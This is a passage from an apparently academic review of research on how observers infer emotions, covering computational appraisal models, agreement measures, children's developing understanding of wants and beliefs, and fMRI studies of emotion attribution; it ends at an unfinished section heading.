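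Tests against behaviour are rarer still. De Melo and colleagues' participants used a partner's face to predict its next move, but the partner was a program whose face was only as informative as the researchers made it. Thornton and Tamir (2021) later found, in *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, that people know which actions tend to follow which. Because this is knowledge about behaviour, it doesn't show that reading someone's emotions improves predictions of what she will do. To show that, researchers would have to compare predictions made with and without knowledge of her reactions.

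### Measures of agreement

Papers in this field report three main measures of agreement, which can rank the same models differently. Suppose observers rate four characters' happiness at 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Model | Predictions | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 0.40 |
| B | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Correlation measures how closely the predictions and ratings follow a straight line, so model A gets a perfect score even though it halves every rating. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, in the units of the rating scale. Concordance puts correlation and the size of the misses into one number:

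concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of ratings + variance of predictions + squared difference between their means)

The choice of measure affects how impressive a result looks. In the experiment with wheels and faces, Ong and colleagues report that giving the model the wheel as well as the face raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.733 to 0.812, but reduced its root-mean-square error only from 1.39 to 1.22 points on the 9-point scale.

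Ratings are noisy, so no model can match them perfectly. Ong and colleagues use the split-half correlation as the upper limit. It measures how closely the average ratings of two random halves of the observers agree. This correlation was 0.938 for the emotion ratings used to build the model and 0.895 for guesses about the hidden spin, where the model's correlation was 0.806.

The real ceiling is probably higher than the split-half correlation of 0.895, because that figure compares two noisy averages, each from only half the observers, whereas a model's predictions need not be noisy. By the standard formulas for reliability, a noise-free model could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with the average of all observers. The wheel model then explains about 69% of the variation that any model could explain, instead of the 81% that a ceiling of 0.895 would suggest.

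A ceiling of this kind also describes only the average observer. Ma de Sousa, Schwyck and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions*, found that lonelier people's expectations about other people's feelings were less like the group average. The association was weak (−0.17), but a model fitted to averages will describe such people less well, even if it scores highly.

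### Removing parts and predicting new cases

The predictions of any model that makes winners happier than losers will correlate fairly well with observers' judgments. It is harder to show that each part of the model is needed and that the model works for cases the modeller didn't use to build it. The Split or Steal model was tested on both points. Removing inverse planning lowered its concordance from 0.854 to 0.762 and left it almost unable to adjust its predictions for individual players.

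If a model fails when one of its parts is removed, it needs the information that part supplies, but people may not process that information in the same way. The version without inverse planning did not use what a player's choice reveals about her wants, so its failure shows that observers learn something from the choice. Another method of learning from choices might have done as well as inverse planning.

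The test with new players also used the same game. A stricter test would fit the model to Split or Steal, then use it to predict emotions in a game with different rules, such as one where two players who both steal each keep a quarter of the pot. The planning part of the model would need only the new payoffs, but the learned definitions of emotion words might not work in the new game, particularly the odd one for surprise.

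### How accurate observers are

Psychologists use the term "empathic accuracy" for how well an observer's judgement matches the agent's own account. In a method that William Ickes and colleagues developed around 1990, two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other person tries to guess what she wrote at each stop, and independent judges score the guesses.

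Jamil Zaki, Niall Bolger and Kevin Ochsner used a variant in 2008. People rated their own feelings continuously while watching videos of themselves describing emotional events, and strangers rated the speakers' feelings from the same videos. Observers who considered themselves empathic were more accurate only when the speaker was emotionally expressive, so accuracy depends on the speaker as well as the observer.

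People seem to be good at judging how feelings usually change. In *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions*, Thornton and Tamir (2017) asked participants how likely a person in one state was to move to another, for instance from tired to frustrated. They compared the answers with changes other people had reported in daily life, using three existing datasets and later two million reports from a website. Participants were accurate, and knowing which emotions resemble each other did not fully explain their accuracy.

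This is accuracy about people in general. Someone may know that tired people often become frustrated and still misjudge whether a particular tired colleague will. Ma de Sousa and colleagues used a weaker standard of accuracy, because they compared predictions about others with the average of what participants said about their own likely transitions. Those self-reports are also judgements, so a mistaken belief that everyone shares would count as accurate.

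People can usually predict whether a future event will make them feel good or bad, and which emotions they will have, but they are worse at predicting how strong the feelings will be and how long they will last, according to a 2003 review by Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, as summarised in the student thesis *Modelling Affective Forecasts*. In *How far in the future can we predict others’ affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked 62 people to judge changes in others' feelings over intervals from 15 minutes to four days. The judgements became less certain as the interval grew.

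Correlation can miss errors of intensity. Suppose observers predict happiness of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the four agents report 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, but each prediction is twice the reported value. A model that reproduces the observers' predictions exactly will make the same error.

Self-reports have problems too. Ong and colleagues point out that people may infer their own feelings by applying a lay theory to their situation and bodily sensations. If so, an agent and an observer could agree simply because both believe that losing ought to hurt. Asking people how they feel at the moment, without mentioning any event, gives them less reason to use such a theory.

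### Attributed and felt happiness in gambles

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked the question in this way. In a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

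happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

The sums run over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain amount if the person chose it, and EV and RPE are the gamble's expected value and prediction error if she chose the gamble. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of past trials fades. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

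The equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings on average. With weights taken from the scanned group, it explained a median of more than 23% in three further experiments. One of these was a smartphone game with 18,420 players, in which the weights had the same signs and general pattern. In 2021, a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

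Total earnings had little to do with happiness. The scanned participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end. When the researchers predicted the final happiness rating from the last ten trials, adding total earnings did not improve the prediction.

On the main point, observers of the wheel game and participants in these gambles agree. For a gamble that has just ended, the last two terms of the equation add up to:

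w₃ × prize − (w₃ − w₂) × expected value

Participants' weight on prediction error (w₃) was larger than their weight on expected value (w₂), so their happiness rose with the prize and fell with the expected value. Ong and colleagues' equation for attributed happiness has the same pattern. Without its absolute prediction error term, it simplifies to 0.0765 × prize − 0.036 × expected value. Observers thus correctly expect a given prize to please people less when they had expected more.

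The two equations differ in other ways. Observers expected bad surprises to matter more than good ones of the same size, but Rutledge and colleagues' equation for felt happiness weights both equally. That equation did better than several alternatives, including some based on utilities, after the researchers accounted for model complexity. It also includes earlier trials, while observers of the wheel saw each character spin only once.

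The importance of the prize itself may be another difference. In Blain and Rutledge (2020), *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, participants had to learn how likely different options were to pay out, and the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Their happiness depended on how the result compared with the probability they had learned, not on how much they won. Observers of the wheel gave considerable weight to the amount, but the wheel required no learning, so both findings could be right.

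Expectations also affect happiness before the result is known. People who chose a gamble with a positive expected value were happier even if they never learned the outcome. If airline passengers hear that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and then learn that the delay will be one hour, Rutledge and colleagues' equation implies that the average passenger will, oddly, end up happier than if nothing had happened. A good test of whether the intuitive theory includes this effect would be to ask observers to predict the passengers' mood, then ask real passengers about theirs.

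### Rival explanations

A model may closely match observers' judgments even if observers reach them in a different way. The simplest alternative is that observers have learned direct links between features of a situation and emotions. They might know that someone who splits and loses everything feels envious, without working out what she wanted or expected. Houlihan and colleagues accept that such links could be learned from data, but object that they wouldn't explain why those features matter. This objection isn't evidence against people using such links.

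An experiment could separate the accounts by changing only what a player knows. Suppose a producer tells the player in advance that her opponent will steal, and she splits anyway. Her choice, her opponent's choice and her winnings are the same as for any other player who splits and loses. A regression on those features will predict the usual surprise and disappointment, while a model that computes appraisals will predict much less of both, because she got what she expected. The regression could include a variable for advance warning, but estimating its weight would require data from such cases.

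Observers may also rely on learned transitions between emotions. Someone who knows that a colleague was angry an hour ago can predict her mood now without considering her goals. There is evidence that such transitions shape how people understand emotions. In the seven studies reported in *Transition dynamics shape mental state concepts* (Thornton, Rmus and colleagues, 2023), people who saw frequent transitions between two unfamiliar mental states judged the states to be more similar.

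Researchers could test whether observers use emotion transitions, appraisals or both by describing two equally sad people who receive the same job offer, which one wanted and the other dreaded. Observers who use only transitions should predict the same change in mood for both people. People could easily use both kinds of knowledge, because appraisal models have no event to evaluate when nothing happens for several hours, and observers may then have only transitions to rely on.

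The third rival is that observers imagine being in the agent's place and report how they would feel. Ma de Sousa and colleagues tested how closely people's predictions for others followed the transitions they reported for themselves, and found that lonelier people relied on their own patterns less. But a close match is hard to interpret, because people could answer both questions from the same general theory. In the wheel game, people predicted stronger reactions for others than for themselves, so observers can't simply be copying the feelings they predict for themselves, though they could start from those feelings and adjust.

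A better test would have observers play Split or Steal themselves, rate their own guilt after stealing, and then predict the guilt of a player whose earlier choices showed that she cared much more about fairness than they did. If observers infer what she wants from her choices, as in the models, their own guilt should affect their predictions less and less as they see more of those choices. If they simulate, their predictions should stay biased towards their own guilt. Inverse planning can also produce a small bias like this if it starts from the assumption that others share the observer's values, so only a bias that persists after plenty of evidence about the player would distinguish the two accounts.

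### Who the observers were and what they saw

Nearly all the evidence about observers comes from a narrow set of people and materials. Ong and colleagues and Houlihan and colleagues recruited their observers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose workers live mostly in the United States. Ma de Sousa and colleagues used seven samples, four of them made up of American undergraduates. If people elsewhere have different ideas about when someone would feel shame or gratitude, these models have been fitted to only one version of the intuitive theory.

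The materials were also simplified. Characters in the wheel game were stick figures with male names, and the faces that went with them came from software. Such characters give observers few clues about personality or mood, so observers may rely on general rules that they would ignore with someone they knew.

The researchers usually supplied the emotion words too, eight for the wheel and 20 for Split or Steal. Observers given a scale for envy will probably use it, even if they wouldn't have thought of envy themselves. Asking people to describe a player's feelings in their own words would show which emotions they attribute without prompting, but researchers would then have to turn thousands of descriptions into numbers to compare them with a model.

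## How children come to reason about emotions caused by wants and beliefs

Adults consider what someone wanted, expected and got all at once, so it is hard to tell from their judgements whether they understand each of these separately. Researchers can remove beliefs from a model to see what changes, but they can't stop an adult from considering beliefs. Young children allow a similar comparison. If they take account of what a person wants years before they take account of what she believes, wants and beliefs are probably separate parts of the intuitive theory.

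The age at which children first succeed at a task shows only that they have the knowledge it tests by then. They may have had it earlier but failed because they lost track of the story or didn't understand the rating scale.

### Infants and goals

Five-month-old infants can tell pleasant faces and voices from unpleasant ones, according to *Calculated Feelings* (2023), a paper on how children infer emotions from probabilities. To expect a particular reaction to an event, they also need some idea of what causes that reaction.

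Skerry and Spelke (2014), in *Preverbal infants identify emotional reactions that are incongruent with goal outcomes*, tested 32 eight-month-olds and 32 ten-month-olds. The infants watched a cartoon circle with a face travel repeatedly to a grey mat, jumping higher when a barrier grew taller. The circle then either cleared the barrier or hit it and rolled back, and either smiled, giggled and bounced, or frowned, cried and rocked from side to side. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so the researchers timed how long they watched each reaction. On average, they watched for 13.8 seconds when the reaction didn't fit the outcome and 11.7 seconds when it did. The effect appeared at both ages.

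Most of the difference in looking time came from crying after a success. When the circle had failed, infants looked about equally long at both reactions. This might mean that they understand how success feels before they understand how failure feels, but the difference between the success and failure results was not statistically significant. Adults who rated the same cartoons found a smile after a failure the strangest reaction.

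Infants looked longer at the crying when it followed a success than when it followed a failure, so a general interest in crying can't explain the result. A simple association might explain it, though. Ong, Asaba and Gweon (2016) point out in *Young children and adults integrate past expectations and current outcomes* that young children could have learned from experience that smiles go with successes, without any theory of why.

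Slightly older infants also distinguish one pleasant reaction from another. In an experiment by Wu, Muentener and Schulz (2017), infants aged 12 to 17 months saw an adult look into a box and exclaim either "Mmmm!" or "Awww!". The infants then reached in and found a toy strawberry or a toy puppy. Those who found the puppy searched longer if they had heard "Mmmm!" than if they had heard "Awww!", as if they expected something tasty to still be inside. The opposite happened with the strawberry. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, *Emotion as information*, Wu reports that infants of this age can also connect reactions to funny, exciting and sad events with their likely causes. These are backward inferences, but they are about the object that caused a reaction, not what the adult wanted or believed.

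### Wants come early

At 18 months, toddlers begin to take into account that other people's wants can differ from their own. In a 1997 study by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed which food she liked and then asked the child for some food. The 18-month-olds gave her the food she had liked, while 14-month-olds gave her the one they preferred themselves. Skerry and Spelke suggest that the younger children may have understood her reaction but struggled to set aside their own preference.

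At two, children expect a person to be happy when her wish comes true and sad when it doesn't. By two or three, they can also use a person's reaction to judge whether she is looking at something she wants. Children therefore begin to infer emotions from wants, and wants from emotions, at around the same age, as expected if both inferences draw on the same knowledge.

Some cases remain difficult for much longer. In a 1984 study by Nicola Yuill, even seven-year-olds had trouble accepting that a person who meant to do harm would feel good when the harm occurred. Adults, by contrast, readily concluded from Grace's pleased face that she had wanted John to die.

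### The lag between beliefs and emotions

Children learn in stages to use beliefs to predict emotions. Harris and colleagues found in 1989 that children aged three to five expect someone to be happy if she thinks a gift box contains treats. Predicting her emotion becomes difficult for them when her belief is false.

The standard test of whether children understand false beliefs is the Sally–Anne task. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, then Anne moves it. Most four-year-olds correctly predict that Sally will look where she left it, while three-year-olds tend to point to where it is now. But children who pass such tests often misjudge how the mistaken person feels. In Bradmetz and Schneider (1999), children knew that a boy called Maxi wrongly believed he had a full bar of chocolate, yet they said he was unhappy because it was gone. Others knew that Little Red Riding Hood believed her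 grandmother was in the bed, but still said she was frightened.

The reported ages vary with the task. *The link between emotion comprehension and cognitive perspective taking* (2023) summarises studies in which children understood false beliefs at five or six but did not understand how these beliefs affect emotions until six or seven. Hadwin and Perner (1991) found that children increasingly recognise between the ages of four and six that someone can be happy because of a false belief.

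The lag between predicting actions and predicting emotions poses a problem for the models. In inverse planning, the same beliefs and desires explain a person's actions and, once appraisals are added, her feelings. A child who knows that Sally wants her toy and that Sally thinks it is in the basket knows enough about Sally's mind to predict both where she will look and that she is untroubled. A child who can predict only where Sally will look either has not yet learned how beliefs affect feelings or can't apply that knowledge in these tasks.

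### Possible explanations

Children may find beliefs harder to understand than wishes. *Preschoolers’ cognitive flexibility and emotion understanding* (2024) found that three- to six-year-olds were best at understanding emotions caused by wishes and external events, and worst at those caused by beliefs. Scores for wishes stayed about the same across these ages, while scores for beliefs rose. The paper suggests that beliefs are harder to grasp because they represent the world and can misrepresent it. This helps to explain why children understand wishes before beliefs. It doesn't explain why children who pass a false-belief test still lag in understanding emotions caused by beliefs, because they already understand that beliefs can be wrong.

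Another possibility is that children's knowledge of reality overrides their understanding of what the character thinks. Preschoolers have learned many links between familiar events and feelings, such as that wolves are frightening. Their errors support this explanation, since they name the feeling that would suit the real situation. They also do well when nothing they know contradicts the character's belief, as with the unopened gift box. Still, children who pass the Sally–Anne task can set aside what they know when predicting an action, so this account has to explain why that is harder when predicting a feeling. Perhaps the wolf suggests a feeling more directly than it suggests what Red Riding Hood will do.

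A third explanation is that children misunderstand the word "surprise". Moll, Kane and McGowan (2016) describe evidence that younger children equate surprise with good things, such as presents, and that children under seven fail to connect it with beliefs when researchers control for how good the outcome is. This could explain some errors about surprise, but not those about Maxi and Red Riding Hood, which involve happiness and fear.

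Finally, the tasks may be too demanding. Scott (2017) found that 20-month-olds expect a person to look surprised, not satisfied, when she discovers that she was wrong. If toddlers understand this, older children must fail the tasks partly because they have trouble following a story and answering questions about it. But predicting how someone will react when she learns the truth differs from judging how she feels while she is still mistaken, and a toddler might associate surprised faces with unexpected events. The finding therefore doesn't show that four-year-olds know how Maxi feels.

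The second and fourth explanations seem most useful to me together: children have to ignore a tempting answer and keep several facts in mind at once. No single experiment described here distinguishes these demands from a real gap in children's knowledge.

### When expectations affect happiness

Children also have to learn that the same result can please one person and disappoint another. In the wheel game, adults expected a player to be happier with a $60 prize if the wheel usually paid less. A child who considered only the prize would expect the player to be equally happy either way.

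Earlier studies suggested that children reach the adult view late. When two characters won the same small teddy bear in a raffle, eight- to ten-year-olds thought the one who had expected a big bear would feel worse, but younger children did not. Asaba, Ong and Gweon (2019) suspected that such expectations seem arbitrary to children because nothing in the story justifies them. In *Integrating Expectations and Outcomes*, the researchers therefore used bowling, where children can see where the ball is heading.

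In their cartoons, one bowler's ball heads for the gutter but curves back, and another's rolls straight at the pins but swerves. Both knock down three of the six pins. In one experiment, the experimenter paused the film and told the children what each bowler expected. In another, the children had to work it out. In the third, they watched each film twice, so that they knew the result in advance and couldn't rely on their own surprise. Only the third is an independent replication, because the 2016 paper had already reported the first two, with the same children.

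| Experiment | Scale | Four-year-olds: gutter ball / straight ball | Five-year-olds: gutter ball / straight ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children heard what each bowler expected (18 per age group) | 1–8 | 5.39 / 5.11 | 5.83 / 4.72 |
| Children had to infer it (20 per age group) | 1–6 | 4.70 / 4.85 | 4.80 / 4.30 |
| Children watched each film twice (32 per age group) | 1–6 | 4.50 / 4.50 | 4.63 / 4.00 |

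The numbers are average ratings of the bowler's happiness at the end. Five-year-olds, like adults, consistently thought the bowler who had feared the gutter was happier, while four-year-olds made no reliable distinction. Across the three experiments combined, the effect was about half a standard deviation at age five and almost exactly zero at age four.

When asked directly which bowler was happier, five-year-olds seemed to choose at random in each experiment. But in the experiments combined, 45 of the 70 chose the bowler whose ball had headed for the gutter, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The distinction is subtle even for adults. In the 2016 paper, 34 of 59 adults said both bowlers were equally happy when given that option.

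#### Whether four-year-olds use expectations at all

In the first experiment in the table, children rated each bowler at the pause and at the end. Four-year-olds raised the sad bowler's rating by 2.44 points and lowered the happy one's by 0.83. The 2016 paper took this as a sign that four-year-olds can use expectations if someone tells them what to expect. The 2019 paper is more cautious, but still argues that children rating only the outcome would not have made such unequal changes.

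That argument doesn't hold up, because the four-year-olds' ratings give no good reason to think that expectations affected their final judgement. The sad face was at 3 on the scale and the happy face at 6. A child might think that knocking down three pins would put anyone at 5.25, whatever they had expected. She would then move the sad bowler up by 2.25 and the happy one down by 0.75, which is almost what the four-year-olds did.

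In the third experiment, most four-year-olds said at the pause that the bowler whose ball was rolling straight felt happy (91%) and that the bowler whose ball was heading for the gutter felt sad (69%). The 19 who got both right still gave the two bowlers nearly the same final ratings. They could link feelings to expectations and to results, but they didn't compare the result with the expectation, as the wheel model's prediction error does. Asaba and colleagues suggest that four-year-olds may also have only a vague idea of how many pins a bowler expects to hit, which would make the comparison harder.

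### Working back from a reaction to a belief

Children seem to go through the same change at about the same age when they infer wants and beliefs from emotions. Wu and Schulz showed 122 children, with an average age of 5.0, a character's expression as she anticipated an outcome and as she saw the actual one. If her expression stayed pleased or stayed displeased, children could tell what she wanted but were unreliable about what she had believed. If it changed from one to the other, only the older children could infer both. Adults succeeded in every condition.

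In principle, an unchanged expression is as informative as a changed one, and it was for the adults who saw both of Grace's faces. Children may find a change easier to reason from because it shows that something went wrong, which prompts them to look for an explanation.

Four- and five-year-olds perform differently on both Ong and colleagues' forward task and this backward task, as expected if children use a single theory in both directions. This is weak evidence for a single theory, because memory, attention and language also improve around that age.

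#### Ignoring surprise

Surprise is another possible clue to a false belief. In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2015) tested slightly older children, with an average age of 5.9. The children used changes in expression, and in this study also stable expressions, to infer wants and beliefs together. But they assumed that a pleased character had held a true belief and a displeased one a false belief, rather than using whether she looked surprised to judge if she had been wrong.

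This rule is sensible if people act on what they believe. Suppose, using invented figures, that people with true beliefs get what they want 90% of the time, people with false beliefs do so 20% of the time, and the two groups are equally common. The chance that a person's belief was true is then 82% if they are pleased and only 11% if they are displeased. The rule fails when someone succeeds by luck, as when a man looks for his keys in the wrong coat and finds his lost wallet.

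Adults who saw a single reaction in Wu and colleagues' plane scenario also ignored surprise, so children aren't the only ones who make this mistake. *Calculated Feelings* reports that children can usually recognise a surprised face at age five, although they continue to improve. If they also think surprise is pleasant, as Moll and colleagues' account implies, they might even take it as a sign of success.

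#### Did Sally see?

*Children can use others' emotional expressions to infer their knowledge* (Wu, Haque and Schulz, 2018) changed the Sally–Anne task by adding a window, through which Sally might have seen her sister Anne hide Sally's favourite book. Sally then came back looking either happy or angry. The researchers asked 62 children whether Sally had seen what Anne did, and where she would look for the book.

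| Age | Correct about whether Sally saw | Correct about where she would look |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 78% | 55% |
| Five | 82% | 66% |
| Six | 83% | 83% |

Even four-year-olds could tell from Sally's face whether she knew about the trick, since people don't get angry about something they haven't noticed. But they couldn't use that knowledge to predict what she would do, although children their age usually pass the standard false-belief task.

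Here the children were better at linking an emotion to knowledge than at linking knowledge to an action, whereas with Maxi they understood the belief but got the feeling wrong. This reversal suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to combine several steps. To say where Sally will look, a child has to work out from her face what she saw, then where she thinks the book is, and then what she will do. The four-year-olds' answers were close to random, which fits with their having lost track of these steps, and they didn't always choose the book's real location as three-year-olds do.

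Children may also be able to answer the question about what Sally saw without considering what she believes about the book. They could just notice that an angry face fits the trick and a happy one doesn't.

### Learning from other people's reactions

Reactions can also teach children about the world. The infants who revised their expectations after seeing someone look surprised may have realised that she had expected something else. *Expecting the Unexpected* acknowledges that they may equally have learned only that surprised faces go with unusual events. The infants all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may show surprise differently or less often, so infants there might learn different signals.

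Children take longer to learn about people from others' surprise than to learn about objects this way. If a teacher looks surprised that a pupil has solved a puzzle, she probably expected him to fail, perhaps because she thinks he isn't very good at puzzles. *When Success Is Surprising* (2025) reports that children aged six to eight can use surprise to infer someone's competence, but four- and five-year-olds can't. It suggests that competence is more abstract than the location of an object or the way a toy works, and that children may start to pay attention to it only when they go to school, where adults often react to how well they do. Comparing children of the same age who started school at different times could help to separate these explanations.

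## Whether the brain represents the appraisals these models use

The evidence so far comes from people's answers to questions about feelings and from how long infants look. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) offers a different kind of measurement. It records changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells, in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. If observers appraise events from the agent's point of view, activity somewhere in their brains should vary with those appraisals, such as whether someone caused the event on purpose.

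### What patterns of activity can show

One approach compares a brain region's overall activity across situations. In *Influence of emotional complexity on the neural substrates*, for example, several regions were more active when people watched videos of situations that would cause an emotion than when they watched neutral ones. But a region could respond more to every emotional situation without distinguishing one emotion from another.

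Pattern analysis instead examines how activity is distributed across a region's voxels. In decoding, researchers train a program on the patterns recorded while people read about, say, proud and grateful characters, then use it to classify patterns from new stories. If it is right more often than chance, the patterns carry information about the difference between pride and gratitude.

Representational similarity analysis tests which theory best describes the differences between patterns of brain activity. Researchers measure how much a region's patterns differ for each pair of emotions, then check whether a theory treats the same pairs as similar. Guilt and fury should have similar patterns if only pleasantness matters, but less similar ones if it also matters who caused the event.

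Neither method shows how a region arrives at its pattern, or that the rest of the brain uses it. A region might carry information about blame because it computes who is to blame or because it receives that information from elsewhere. Decoding can also beat chance without distinguishing between specific emotions. A program that could only tell good feelings from bad ones would pick the right emotion out of 20 about 10% of the time, twice the chance rate.

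### A shared code for faces and situations

In the causal graph, an event and a face are both evidence about the same emotion. In *A Common Neural Code for Perceived and Inferred Emotion*, Skerry and Saxe (2014) looked for a pattern of brain activity corresponding to this shared variable. People in the scanner saw moving faces with pleasant or unpleasant expressions, and short animations in which only the situation revealed whether a character felt good or bad. Skerry and Saxe trained a program on activity patterns from one kind of material and tested it on the other.

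This worked in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. What the program learned carried over between the faces and the animations, so it can't have been a visual feature of either. Other regions carried information about only one of the two.

Decoding of this kind is far from perfect. *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (Skerry and Saxe, 2015) repeated the test of pleasant against unpleasant feelings with written stories. The program was right 61.0% of the time using activity from the dorsal (upper) part of the medial prefrontal cortex and 60.3% using the middle part, compared with 50% for guessing. This replicates the earlier result with new material, though the same researchers did both studies.

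A shared code for good and bad is also compatible with more than one version of the graph, because the pattern could represent how the character feels or the appraisal that she got what she wanted. Separating the theories requires finer distinctions than good versus bad.

### Twenty emotions in 200 stories

The main part of the 2015 study tested such distinctions. Twenty-two people read 200 short stories in the scanner, ten for each of 20 emotions, including jealousy, nostalgia and gratitude. In one story, an airline loses the luggage containing the camping gear Caitlin needs for her holiday and refuses to compensate her. In another, Naomi's company announces huge payroll cuts, and the next day her boss asks her to come into his office and close the door. The stories described no facial expressions or other reactions, so readers had to infer the feeling from the event.

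Participants rated only how intense the character's experience was, on a scale from 1 to 4. This kept their attention on the character, but their button presses didn't reveal which emotion they had in mind. A separate group recruited online chose from the 20 labels and picked the intended one 65% of the time, against a chance level of 5%. (Saxe and Houlihan later gave this figure as 63%.)

The researchers focused on brain regions associated with reasoning about minds. They located these regions in each person by comparing activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about photographs that no longer match reality. The regions include the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, the precuneus, and part of the right superior temporal sulcus.

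The program identified the emotion more often than chance in all of these regions. When the researchers searched the whole brain, decoding worked mostly within the same network. The program was also better at recognising the emotions that the online group labelled most consistently. This makes it more likely that the patterns are related to people's judgements, although the program was still much less accurate than the people were.

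### Appraisals against simpler descriptions

To find out what the patterns represent, Skerry and Saxe had 250 other people rate the stories. Some rated 38 event features drawn from appraisal theory, such as whether someone caused the situation intentionally or it happened by accident. Others rated how much the character felt each of six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), or how pleasant and how intense the situation was for her (its valence and arousal).

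They first checked, without using the brain scans, how well each set of ratings identified the intended emotion. A program using the 38 features was right for 57% of the stories it had not been trained on, nearly as often as the people who chose labels for the stories. It did much better than a program using valence and arousal, but its advantage over one using the six basic emotions was less certain (p = 0.031).

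The researchers then compared the scans with each description by computing rank correlations between the two sets of distances. The table gives the average for the two prefrontal regions, which they analysed in 20 of the 22 people.

| Description of the stories | Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex | Middle medial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 38 event features | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.06 | 0.04 |
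| Six basic emotions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| How often people confused the 20 labels | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 separate, equally different categories | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Words used in the stories | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In both regions, the event features did significantly better than every alternative, including reading difficulty, sentence structure and rated intensity. Having more features doesn't by itself raise the score, because the comparison has no weights to fit. The two rows about labels test whether the features did best only because they separate the 20 emotions most cleanly. If so, a description made of 20 separate categories should have done at least as well.

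The correlations are tiny. A rank correlation of 0.08 means that when we compare two pairs of emotions, say proud and joyful with guilty and furious, the scan and the ratings agree about which pair is more alike roughly 54% of the time. Noise in individual scans probably explains much of this, since the correlations for the group were 0.28 and 0.21. Still, in individual scans the correlation for the event features was only 0.02 higher than for valence and arousal, so the result is better evidence that valence and arousal leave something out than that these 38 features are the right ones.

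The 38 features also include pleasantness and whether the event suited the character's goals, so valence was part of the description that best matched the scans. A set of ten features, chosen because they captured most of what was distinctive in the ratings, matched the scans almost as well (0.08 and 0.05). *Neuropsychology* (2015), a commentary on the study, describes it as showing that attributions involve many abstract features rather than a small set of emotion categories.

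The evidence is weaker outside the medial prefrontal cortex. The event features had the highest correlation in nearly every other region associated with reasoning about minds, but they did not significantly outperform all the alternatives in any of them. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the words used in the stories matched best.

There are hints that the regions do different jobs. When the researchers split the data in half, patterns from the two halves were slightly more similar within the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and within the right temporoparietal junction than between the two regions (0.178 against 0.164). Combining all the regions also improved decoding of the 20 emotions, although extra voxels can help just by averaging out noise.

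### Evidence for two dimensions

*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) supports the simpler description. Ma and Kragel scanned people while they followed gradual changes in feeling, conveyed by morphing facial expressions or sequences of phrases. They looked for a signal like that of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. In fMRI, the corresponding signal rises and falls with every 60-degree change of direction. Here, the direction was that of movement through a space whose axes were valence and arousal.

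Ma and Kragel found this signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for both faces and phrases. Signals there that reflected distance within the space also predicted participants' judgements from trial to trial.

This conflicts with the 2015 study less than it might seem to. The event features there performed best in every region except the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Also, a task built around movement in two dimensions can show that the brain represents those two, but not whether it also represents a third, such as who was to blame.

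### The observer's own feelings

The patterns might also reflect what readers felt themselves. Someone who reads about Caitlin's luggage may become a little annoyed, and a scan can't easily distinguish the reader's own annoyance from the annoyance they attribute to Caitlin. In *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014) found that patterns for how pleasant people's own experiences were held for both pictures and tastes, so a general code for good and bad need not concern other people.

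Attributed and felt emotions overlap in the brain. In the 2014 study by Skerry and Saxe, one part of the medial prefrontal cortex had a code shared by faces and animations that also applied to events affecting the participants themselves. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, which used films, found that both kinds of emotion involved largely the same regions, including the temporoparietal junction and the precuneus. This is weaker evidence of a shared code, because one region can have two quite different patterns of activity.

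This overlap is consistent with observers imagining themselves in the agent's place, but also with people applying one intuitive theory to themselves and others. Simple emotional contagion is a less plausible explanation for the 20-emotion result, because readers don't usually feel guilty when they learn that a character does.

In *Neural signatures of emotional inference and experience align during social consensus*, Reddan, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied the relation between attributed and felt emotion by scanning 100 observers as they watched videos of people describing important events in their lives. Both the speakers and the observers rated how intense the speakers' emotions were. One model used the observers' brain activity to predict the speakers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.50, and another used it to predict the observers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.53.

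The two models agreed more closely from moment to moment when observers were more accurate. So an observer's brain activity may contain usable information about the speaker that doesn't always inform the observer's judgement. But the first model drew partly on regions involved in understanding speech, so it could have picked up how the speaker was talking without any inference about the speaker's feelings. The study also measured only intensity, not whether observers were considering the speaker's goals.

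### Results that vary with the task and the person

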